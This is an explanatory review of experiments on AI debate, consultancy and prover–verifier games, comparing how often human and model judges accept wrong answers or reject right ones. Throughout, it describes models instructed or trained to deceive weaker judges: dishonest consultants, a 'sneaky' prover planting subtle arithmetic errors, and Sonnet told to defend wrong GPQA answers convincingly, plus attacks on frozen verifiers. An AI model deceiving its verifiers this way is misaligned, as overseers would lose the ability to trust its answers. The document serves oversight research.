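With only about 38 honest and 38 dishonest GPT-4 consultancies, the 13-point gap amounts to about five sessions, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −5 to 31 points. Judges may therefore have been equally accurate with honest and dishonest GPT-4 consultants. The evidence is stronger for the 28-point gap with human consultants, which has an interval of about 11 to 45 points, and for the difference between the human and GPT-4 patterns. All these intervals are slightly too narrow because some sessions shared a story or a question.

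Judges soon lost their advantage over a lying GPT-4. Khan and colleagues began their main test with human judges in December 2023, using GPT-4-Turbo, a later version. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. Twenty-one judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were chosen from 30 recruits by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, so the selection didn't rely on the answer key. Every session had three rounds and at most 900 words of argument. Judges could ask questions between rounds in half of the conditions and read a finished transcript in the other half.

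The judges chose the wrong answer 161 times, in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. They struggled mainly with consultants who defended the wrong answer, and individual judges also differed most from one another there. The researchers' labels for the causes of error make it possible to estimate the split. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In another 13%, a consultant defending the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. If half of the consultants defended the wrong answer, these figures imply the following ranges:

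accuracy with a consultant defending the right answer: 89% to 94%,

accuracy with a consultant defending the wrong answer: 62% to 67%.

Accuracy in debates was 88%. Judges therefore did at least as well with a truthful consultant as with two debaters, and debate's whole 10-point advantage came from sessions in which the consultant defended the wrong answer. These consultants now succeeded about a third of the time, close to the 40% success rate of human consultants a few months earlier.

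Language model judges were easier to fool than human judges. They were right in 76% of debates but only 54% of consultancies. Because Khan and colleagues ran each consultancy question once with each answer, 54% accuracy means that consultants won only 8 percentage points more often when they defended the correct answer. The models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how today's models would do as consultants or judges.

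### Causes of the wrong verdicts

Both teams read the sessions that their judges got wrong and labelled the causes, sometimes giving one error several labels. Michael and colleagues did this for about two dozen consultancies and two dozen debates with human speakers. Khan and colleagues did it for all 161 errors in sessions with GPT-4-Turbo. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts with each label.

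| Cause | Human consultancies | Human debates | GPT-4-Turbo consultancies | GPT-4-Turbo debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Honest side used its evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked something clear | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |

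Errors in consultancies are so lopsided because their most common cause can only arise when the consultant is arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues explain that when questioning turns up no evidence for the other answer, the judge cannot tell whether the consultant is honest and no such evidence exists, or the consultant is dishonest and is hiding it.

In a debate, an opponent can produce the missing passage, so most errors come from an honest debater who fails to do so. Both teams see this as encouraging because a better debater would find the passage. But a better dishonest debater would also be harder to answer, and Michael and colleagues note that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have worked. Requiring a second round would be a simpler remedy for some errors. In a quarter of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the judge had stopped after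 one round, before either side could rebut the other.

In 26% of the wrongly judged GPT-4-Turbo debates, the true answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference beyond the text. Skill might not solve this problem. If judges usually reject such answers, their errors depend on which answer is true, and debate would push debaters towards whatever is easiest to quote. The researchers labelled only the wrongly judged debates, so the error rate for these answers is unknown. Calculating it would also require knowing how many correctly judged debates had true answers that were hard to quote.

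A language model judge can itself be the weak point in a debate. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that their best judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that language models tend to answer with popular falsehoods. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting the question in a way that suited its answer.

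### Why two-debater studies seldom split by kind of answer

In a standard debate, splitting results by honesty gives no new information. One debater defends the true answer and the other defends the false one, so the honest side's win rate is the judge's accuracy. Instead, experimenters have to sort the debates by a property of the answers, such as whether the true answer is "yes".

Splitting accuracy by which answer is true is difficult with reading-comprehension questions. One QuALITY question might ask why a captain turned back, and another what a doctor thinks of her patient. The true answers have nothing in common, so there is no shared category like "yes" to split on. Researchers could create one by asking people who have not read the story which answer sounds more likely. But the human test by Khan and colleagues had only 47 questions, which would leave about two dozen on each side,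 too few to detect anything but a very large gap in accuracy.

Researchers also had little reason to check whether judges' accuracy depended on which answer was true. They wanted to know whether debate helps at all, and their judges had almost no prior opinions about the stories. The accuracies of 84% and 88% in human-judged debates are consistent with a judge who errs equally often in both cases, but also with one who is right 98% of the time when the true answer sounds likelier and about 75% of the time when it doesn't.

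Some datasets would make it easy to split accuracy by which answer is true, because every question has the same possible answers. Kenton and colleagues included one of these, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. However, they split their debates by whether the stronger model would itself have given the right answer.

### When the stronger model picks its own side

In ordinary use, a model would argue for the answer it thinks is right, which risks persuading the judge when the model is mistaken. Kenton and colleagues studied this in 2024 using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the consultant and both debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B). All of these models are now several generations old.

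When the researchers assigned the sides, debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy. They reused the same sessions to study what happens when the model chooses which side to defend. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which it had defended the answer it gave. In each debate, they called the debater defending that answer the protagonist. Gemini's direct answer was right on 88% of the questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images.

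Judges were no longer more accurate overall with debate. For questions with a hidden article, they were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with a consultant. Splitting the results by whether Gemini was right shows that judges followed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, so their accuracy was high on its correct choices and low on its mistakes. In debates, they were much better at noticing a protagonist's mistakes and somewhat worse at recognising its correct answers.

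An example with invented numbers shows how the average accuracies can match. Suppose a model's own answer is right on 84% of questions. A judge who sides with the consultant 95% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right, has an accuracy of 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.05 ≈ 81%. A judge of debates who is right 86% of the time when the model's answer is right, and 55% of the time when it is wrong, has an accuracy of 0.84 × 0.86 + 0.16 × 0.55 ≈ 81%. But the consultancy judge accepts 95% of the model's wrong answers, while the debate judge accepts 45%. Training on the consultancy verdicts would reward the model for almost all of its own answers, including the wrong ones.

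But part of the gap between right and wrong choices may have nothing to do with persuasion. A strong model mostly makes mistakes on hard questions, and a weaker judge will find those questions hard too. Kenton and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared open and assigned consultancy. When the consultant defended the right answer, judges were about equally accurate in both. When it defended the wrong one, they were less accurate in open consultancy. The open sessions are a subset of the assigned ones, so Gemini had the same instructions in both, and the difference must come from which questions are in the subset. Gemini may also argue better for the wrong answer on the questions where it chose that answer, because it finds the answer plausible.

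Wrong answer keys would also collect in this group, because a correct answer counts as a mistake when the key is wrong.

For these reasons, the drop in accuracy from Gemini's right choices to its wrong ones overstates how much harm the arguments did. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because both formats used the same questions and the same choices by Gemini, so question difficulty cannot explain why judges caught more of its mistakes in debates.

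### Adding a critic to a model's own answer

Kenton and colleagues suggested a further version in which both debaters choose their side and may agree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests something close to this. A proposer writes its own solution to a problem and defends it. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison is a consultancy with the same solution and no critic. The problems are 976 programming tasks, with solutions checked by hidden tests, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the answer must match a hidden grid exactly.

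Adding the critic improved verdicts for three of the five pairs of models. In those three, wrong acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and wrong rejections stayed roughly flat, both measured as shares of all questions. The proposers were wrong on only a quarter to two fifths of the questions, so the drops in wrong acceptances are larger as a share of wrong solutions. The table gives the approximate error rates after this conversion.

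| Proposer and critic; judge | Wrong solutions accepted: consultancy | Wrong solutions accepted: debate | Right solutions rejected: consultancy | Right solutions rejected: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B; Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 61% | 33% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro; Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 49% | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6; Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 70% | 47% | 4% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120B; gpt-oss-20B (code) | 42% | 42% | 7% | 5% |
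| Qwen3.5-35B; Qwen3-4B (code) | 38% | 43% | 16% | 12% |

The judge's errors remained very uneven even where the critic helped. With Opus 4.5 as judge, 81% of debate verdicts were right, but the judge accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions and rejected almost none of the right ones. The puzzle results also rest on few cases. Opus 4.6 gave 47 wrong solutions, of which the judge accepted 33 without the critic and 22 with it.

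One programming task shows how a critic can help. The proposer's code had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number, but its check for impossible requests was too weak. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked, and accepted the solution. The critic pointed out that three nodes always give a total of at least 5. The judge then worked through a request for a total of 3, which the code should have refused, and rejected the solution.

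### A judge that began by rejecting too much

When Opus 4.5 saw only a solution, with no arguments, it rejected about a third of the right ones, whereas the other two judges that benefited leaned towards accepting. The figures for Opus 4.5, converted in the same way, show how each kind of argument changed its verdicts. J is the acceptance rate for right solutions minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

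| What Opus 4.5 saw | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solution only | 65% | 40% | 0.25 | 63% |
| The solution and the proposer's defence | 96% | 70% | 0.26 | 70% |
| A full debate with the critic | 99% | 47% | 0.52 | 81% |

Hearing the proposer's defence raised accuracy by seven points. But it made the judge about 30 points more likely to accept a solution, whether right or wrong, so J hardly changed. Accuracy rose only because most of the solutions were right. Training on these verdicts would favour right solutions over wrong ones no more strongly than training on the judge's unaided verdicts. Hearing the critic, by contrast, doubled J.

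A critic's apparent benefit can therefore depend on the baseline. Compared with consultancy, the critic mainly stopped Opus 4.5 from accepting wrong solutions. When the baseline was Opus 4.5 seeing the solution alone, the critic's opening statement mainly persuaded it to accept right ones, raising its acceptance rate by 33.3 points for right solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones. For the Qwen3.5-35B judge, in the same comparison, the acceptance rate changed by only 1.8 points for right solutions and fell by 35.0 points for wrong ones.

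### The two pairs that did not benefit

Adding a critic made no detectable difference to the overall score for the other two pairs, though the tests could have missed a small one. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, as models often are, so this cannot explain why only three pairs benefited. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

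For gpt-oss, the critic agreed with about 53% of the wrong solutions, while the judge alone accepted only about 40%. The critic was slightly better at recognising right solutions, but overall the judge had nothing to gain by following it. For Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, the critic agreed with about 37% of wrong solutions and disagreed with 16% of right ones. The judge alone accepted 32% of wrong solutions and rejected 21% of right ones, so the critic and the judge were about equally good.

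The judges in these pairs also checked for themselves less often in debates than in consultancies. Claude Opus reviewed samples of the transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Among correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and Qwen3-4B in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. The judges in the three successful pairs did so in at least 88% of both. No human verified Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large to be an accident of sampling.

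In one debate, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of test cases in which the program handled zero through a special rule. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of their experiments, describes this as treating the critic's words as testimony instead of as a claim to check. Because the experiment had only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, it cannot show whether a careful judge would benefit from a critic no better than itself, or whether a careless judge would benefit from a much better critic.

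### How far the result depends on the set-up

The benefit of debate also varied with the judge's instructions. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example themselves. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 in consultancies rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score in debates barely changed, so the benefit fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues say that the sceptical prompt had mostly added wrong rejections, but these explain only part of the rise. In consultancies under the original prompt, the judge wrongly rejected correct solutions on only 3.5% of all questions, and removing all of these errors would have raised macro-F1 to only about 0.73. The simpler prompt must also have helped the judge to recognise wrong solutions.

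The benefit of debate also fell, to 3.3 points, when Qwen3.5-122B judged the same transcripts in place of Qwen3.5-35B, because the stronger judge needed less help. Giving the judge a second consultant, with its own solution and defence, did not help as the critic did. It made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions.

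An earlier experiment by the same team shows how a split can mislead when the answer key is unreliable. On BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, adding debate appeared to raise the wrong-acceptance rate from 30% to 90%. The researchers traced much of this increase to the tests that decided which programs were correct. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge accepted them, but these verdicts counted as wrong because the programs failed the test. An automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the tasks, most often an ambiguous description.

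## Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections in prover–verifier games

The experiment with a critic showed that how often a judge accepts wrong solutions can depend on the arguments it is given. The theory behind prover–verifier games addresses this dependence. It comes from work on interactive proofs in computer science, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true.

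### Completeness and soundness

A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. Neural networks and people make mistakes, so Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, allow some error in each property:

completeness: for every true claim, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c when it faces the intended prover,

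soundness: for every false claim, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε_s, whichever prover it faces.

Here ε_c is an upper bound on the wrong-rejection rate and ε_s is an upper bound on the wrong-acceptance rate. The two bounds must add up to less than 1, so Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, is above zero.

The ceilings apply to each claim separately. A verifier that always accepts the same 20 of 100 false claims has a wrong-acceptance rate of 20%, but its ε_s is 1, because it accepts each of those 20 with probability 1.

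Soundness is also much harder to test than completeness. Experimenters can show that a verifier is complete with just one prover that convinces it of true claims, but to show that it is sound, they would have to rule out every prover that might fool it, including ones nobody has built. Suppose a verifier accepts 38% of the incorrect solutions from one prover and 70% of those from another. Its ε_s is then at least 0.70, even if a third prover fools it only 10% of the time. Apart from sampling error, a measured wrong-acceptance rate is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case rate. A measured wrong-rejection rate may be too high, because a prover that explained itself better might lower it.

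### Possible recall and guaranteed precision

Anil and colleagues express the same goals through recall, the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. They want some prover to be able to achieve perfect recall, and they want precision to be perfect whatever the prover does. Perfect precision means no wrong acceptances. Below 100%, precision also depends on the share of all claims that are true, so it does not determine the wrong-acceptance rate by itself.

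Whether the game leads to such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. The prover's loss on each problem is −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes", whether or not "yes" is right. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to half the problems and the prover commits first. If its messages reveal the right answer, the verifier learns to give p close to 0 whenever that answer is "no", and the prover's loss on those problems grows without limit. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, because the verifier can then do no better than p = ½, which limits the prover's loss to log 2 ≈ 0.69 per problem.

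If the verifier commits to a rule first, before seeing the problem, it does best with one that only true claims can satisfy, so the prover has to supply real proofs. Anil and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of this version (a stable pair of strategies) is complete and sound. Their proof assumes that the prover always sends the same message for the same problem. Hammond and Adam-Day showed that without this assumption and a similar one about the verifier, the game can have an equilibrium that is not complete and sound, even when a complete and sound protocol exists. In their version, the verifier minimises the sum of its worst error rate on any true claim and its worst error rate on any false claim, instead of its average error.

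Anil and colleagues tried the game on two toy tasks with small neural networks. In one, the verifier must decide whether a 10-by-10 image contains a plus sign of a certain colour, but it can check only part of the image. The prover sends it a location to check. When there is no such plus sign, the prover sends the location of the most similar patch, and a well-trained verifier checks that patch and outputs "no".

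A verifier might achieve high accuracy in training by recognising some accidental sign that the prover is bluffing, without learning to check proofs. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by searching directly for the most convincing message. Verifiers that had trained with a fully cooperative prover kept a recall of 1.0 but had a specificity of 0.0, meaning that they accepted every false claim as well as every true one. The results tables label the second figure precision, but the captions call it specificity, which fits the results because a verifier that accepts every true claim must have a precision above zero. Verifiers trained in the game had a recall of 1.0 and a specificity of 1.0, or 0.99 in one of the attacks on the image task. Their wrong-acceptance rate under attack was therefore at most about 1%,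 although the researchers note that the verifier might still accept false proofs that are difficult to find.

### Training against a sneaky prover

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family and to school mathematics. They required soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful one, because people would be using those models' answers. They could not test even that fully, so they looked for a verifier that accepts most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and few of the incorrect solutions that a limited search can find.

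Each round of training starts with a fresh verifier, which learns from equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. In later rounds, these include solutions from earlier provers, so the verifier sees the tricks that worked before. The prover then trains against this verifier. It is a single model, randomly assigned to be helpful or sneaky on each problem. If a solution scores above the average for its problem, the prover's reward is the difference when the solution fits the role (correct if helpful, incorrect if sneaky) and minus the difference otherwise. Solutions that score below average receive a fixed penalty.

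The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot over the rounds. In a late example, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet and a gallon covers 400. The solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of such solutions. The worst portion kept scoring very low, but the average rose from round to round, so the rest of the solution was increasingly sound.

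### Measuring the verifier's robustness

The verifier in this experiment scores each solution but has no threshold for acceptance, so it has no wrong-acceptance or wrong-rejection rate. However, Kirchner and colleagues plotted the average scores of correct and incorrect solutions separately. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions ended up scoring as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, or higher. Any threshold low enough to accept the average correct solution would also have accepted the average incorrect one.

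In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to get that far. This could have been because it shared a model with the helpful prover, so the researchers also trained separate attackers against the frozen verifiers, using three different rewards. Two of the attacks counted as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were incorrect and these incorrect solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third attacker was rewarded for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct, and its attack counted as successful once fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct.

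Attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds and against larger ones. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training compute, after the first round no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it was a thousandth of the size, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

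The number of steps measures how much effort it takes to fool a verifier, but it is a poor measure of how often the verifier is fooled. A verifier that withstands 8,000 steps might still be fooled after 20,000. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the family.

They also ran a test called balanced best-of-n. For each problem, they gathered n solutions from the helpful prover, half of them correct, and checked whether the solution the verifier scored highest was correct. A verifier that scored at random would succeed half the time. Because half of every set is correct, the result does not improve just because the prover gets better at mathematics. The verifiers did better on this test in later rounds. But the test only measures how well the verifier ranks solutions, so it cannot show whether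 the verifier would tend to accept or reject too many. The incorrect solutions are also the helpful prover's unintentional mistakes, which may be easier to spot than the sneaky prover's deliberate ones.

As in the toy tasks, a verifier could score well by recognising which of the two prover roles wrote a solution. A very small model could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last round. Later verifiers therefore had less opportunity to use this shortcut.

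### How well people judged the solutions

In the main human study, 75 contractors judged solutions from the helpful provers, the untrained prover and a prover trained only to get the right answer. They had 45 seconds for each solution and made 15,983 judgments. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each prover. The study excluded four people who did no better than chance and problems that a prover had always or never solved.

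Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as the untrained prover's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. They did much worse with the prover trained only for correct answers, whose solutions became largely unintelligible.

This study could have given both error rates, and its balanced design makes them easy to compare, but Kirchner and colleagues report only mean accuracy, even in the appendix that describes the study. Separate rates matter because contractors who ran out of time were told to guess from what they had read so far, and someone who has found no mistake halfway through might tend to accept. If so, wrong acceptances would make up most of the errors. Another problem is that contractors had to judge the whole solution, while a solution's label depended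 only on its final answer. Rejecting a flawed argument that happened to reach the right number would therefore have counted as a wrong rejection.

The results for the sneaky prover come from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute for each solution. Nearly all of the sneaky prover's solutions were incorrect by the end of a round, so accuracy on them is close to one minus the wrong-acceptance rate. Accuracy was fairly high but fell over the rounds, which suggests that contractors accepted more and more incorrect solutions. However, they saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data. Fatigue could produce the same decline even if the solutions had not become subtler. The paper's abstract lists the decline among its main findings without this warning.

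### Code with planted bugs

Hammond and Adam-Day's verifiers do accept or reject, and their test is balanced. They took two human-written programs for each of many coding problems and had GPT-4o mini plant a subtle bug in one of them, typically by changing only seven characters. GPT-4o then played the prover and GPT-4o mini the verifier, and both were trained for eight rounds in several versions of the game.

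The results include precision and recall for each version. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, these are enough to recover both error rates:

wrong-rejection rate = 1 − recall,

wrong-acceptance rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

For example, a verifier with 60% recall and 80% precision rejects 40% of the correct programs and accepts 15% of the buggy ones (0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.15).

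Accuracy rose most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone, in the versions where the verifier questions one prover or two provers that cannot communicate. These versions also had fewer wrong rejections than the others. The verifier rejected too often in debates and when it worked alone, and the training method made this worse because the models learned only from attempts in which the verifier was right. When a verifier rarely accepts anything, most of its correct verdicts are rejections, so training on them made it reject even more. Replacing some of its verdicts with the true answer during training greatly reduced the problem.

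Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test item ten times and counted the items that the verifier got wrong every time. This count comes closer to measuring soundness than an average does, because it includes only programs on which the verifier is reliably wrong. Most versions of the game had fewer of these items than the verifier working alone, and the corrected training method reduced the number in every version.

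### Separating correct answers from checkable ones

Kirchner and colleagues define completeness as requiring the prover both to solve every problem and to convince the verifier. Training for both lowered the prover's accuracy to about 60%, compared with 80% for a prover trained only to be correct. They call this loss the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, argue that a model can give checkable proofs on the problems it gets right even if it gets others wrong. Their definition of completeness requires only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions, which means a wrong-rejection rate of zero. They also extend soundness to every possible incorrect solution, from any model.

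Their game divides the prover's work between a solver and a translator. The solver first learns to answer correctly and then stays fixed. A "faithful" translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that a verifier can check them, and is meant to keep the same answers. A "sneaky" translator receives the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. On 1,024 test problems, the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had probably become more robust.

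Kim and Lee give no error rates for the verifier and did not test human judges. The wrong-acceptance rate would be particularly useful because the solver is wrong on 43% of problems and the faithful translator has to present those answers too. In training, they penalised the translator for making a wrong answer more convincing than average, but they do not report how often the verifier accepted wrong answers.

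### Honest mistakes and deliberate lies on GPQA

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests whether ordinary language models can play prover and verifier without special training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims. The verifier challenges the weakest claim, possibly several times, and then accepts or rejects. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it. The questions come from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder collection.

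Sedoc and colleagues report how many answers the verifier accepted and how many of those were right, but not the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the counts needed to calculate both rates, sorting the runs by whether the prover's initial answer was right.

| Prover; verifier | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers not accepted | J |
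|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6; Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 50 of 151 (33%) | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4; GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 70 of 153 (46%) | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro; Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 81 of 190 (43%) | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6; Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 72 of 96 (75%) | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 57 of 215 (27%) | 0.37 |

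Verifiers with similar precision can accept wrong answers at very different rates. On GPQA, about 97% of accepted answers were right for both the GPT-5.4 and Gemini pairs, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted 4% of wrong answers and Flash-Lite accepted 38%. Flash-Lite's precision was high mainly because its prover was wrong on only eight questions. With so few cases, its true wrong-acceptance rate could be from about 14% to 69%.

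On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 17 points higher for wrong answers to 3 points higher for right ones, so Haiku may have been guessing. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate.

In all these runs, the prover defended the answer it thought was right. To test soundness more directly, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, the verifier, did not know this and accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). In a second test, they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), though the increase could easily be due to chance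 (p = 0.307).

Zhang and colleagues do not treat these figures as an upper limit on the wrong-acceptance rate, because they cover only two ways of deceiving the verifier. Their data support this caution, since Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes on GPQA, a higher rate than for the deliberate lies. With only 47 honest mistakes, the difference may be due to chance. But honest mistakes also tend to fall on hard questions, while the lies covered easy ones as well. A deceiver that lied only on the hard questions might get far more than 9% of its lies accepted.

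The deception tests also contain no right answers. A verifier that rejected everything would score perfectly, so the low rates mean little without Haiku's results on honest answers, where it failed to accept a third of the right ones.

### Which studies give both error rates

| Study | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Both rates, for small networks under attack |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | Precision and recall on balanced data, which determine both rates |
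| Zhang and colleagues | Both rates for honest provers; wrong acceptances only for deceptive ones |
| Sedoc and colleagues | Precision, share accepted and overall accuracy, which allow an estimate of both rates |
| Kirchner and colleagues, verifier | Average scores for correct and incorrect solutions, but no acceptance rates |
| Kirchner and colleagues, main human study | Mean accuracy only |
| Kirchner and colleagues, pilot | Accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions, with a flawed design |
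| Kim and Lee | Neither rate |

None of these studies gives both rates for human judges. Kirchner and colleagues' results for humans are averages or cover only one kind of solution, and the other studies used only neural networks as judges.

### Checks that work against any prover

A limit that holds for every prover has to come from how the verifier checks, because testing can't cover every prover. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a language model that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap, and checks one at random against the original records. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correct check finds a problem at least 1% of the time, regardless of any argument the model gives.

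Repeating the check lowers the wrong-acceptance rate, but each repetition also gives the organiser another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. Suppose the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time. A bad schedule then passes one check with probability at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991, and it takes 332 checks to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%. If every mistake led to a rejection, a good schedule would almost certainly fail at least one of those checks.

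Stronger checks make the problem manageable. In another example by Zhang and colleagues, each check catches a false claim 80% of the time if the person carries it out correctly, which happens about 98% of the time. Using between two and eleven checks then keeps the wrong-acceptance rate below 10% and the wrong-rejection rate below 20%. The guarantee depends on knowing how reliably people carry out the checks, even when a model presents its evidence confusingly. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested this with human reviewers.

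## Swapping the order of the answers or the side that has a feature

When a judge picks the right answer in a debate, the arguments may have persuaded it, or it may prefer whichever answer comes first. To help distinguish these explanations, experimenters ask for a second verdict on the same transcript with the two answers swapped, so that answer A becomes answer B and the arguments for it move from first place to second. The judge must not remember the first reading. A language model has no memory of it when started afresh, but a person would recognise the debate, so experiments with human judges have to show the two orders to different people.

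### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a language model judges 1,000 debates in both orders. Each question falls into one of four groups.

| The judge picks | Questions | Right when the truth is first? | Right when the truth is second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer both times | 620 | Yes | Yes |
| The false answer both times | 180 | No | No |
| The first answer both times | 140 | Yes | No |
| The second answer both times | 60 | No | Yes |

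The counts give the judge's swap consistency and its accuracy under three ways of ordering the answers:

swap consistency = (620 + 180) ÷ 1,000 = 80%,

accuracy with the truth always first = (620 + 140) ÷ 1,000 = 76%,

accuracy with the truth always second = (620 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 68%,

accuracy with random order = (620 + ½ × 140 + ½ × 60) ÷ 1,000 = 72%.

The 8-point difference between 76% and 68% comes entirely from the 200 questions on which the judge reversed its verdict, so McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results, compares only the 140 reversals in one direction with the 60 in the other. If the judge had no overall preference for a position, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tests. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 11 points.

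If the 200 reversals had split into 100 and 100, swap consistency would still be 80%, but accuracy would be 72% in either order. The judge might then be partly guessing, or it might favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports such a split for small models on law-school admission questions. Shuffling the answer choices changed their results on 25–30% of questions, about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The paper attributes the changes to randomness, although order effects that differ between questions could produce the same pattern.

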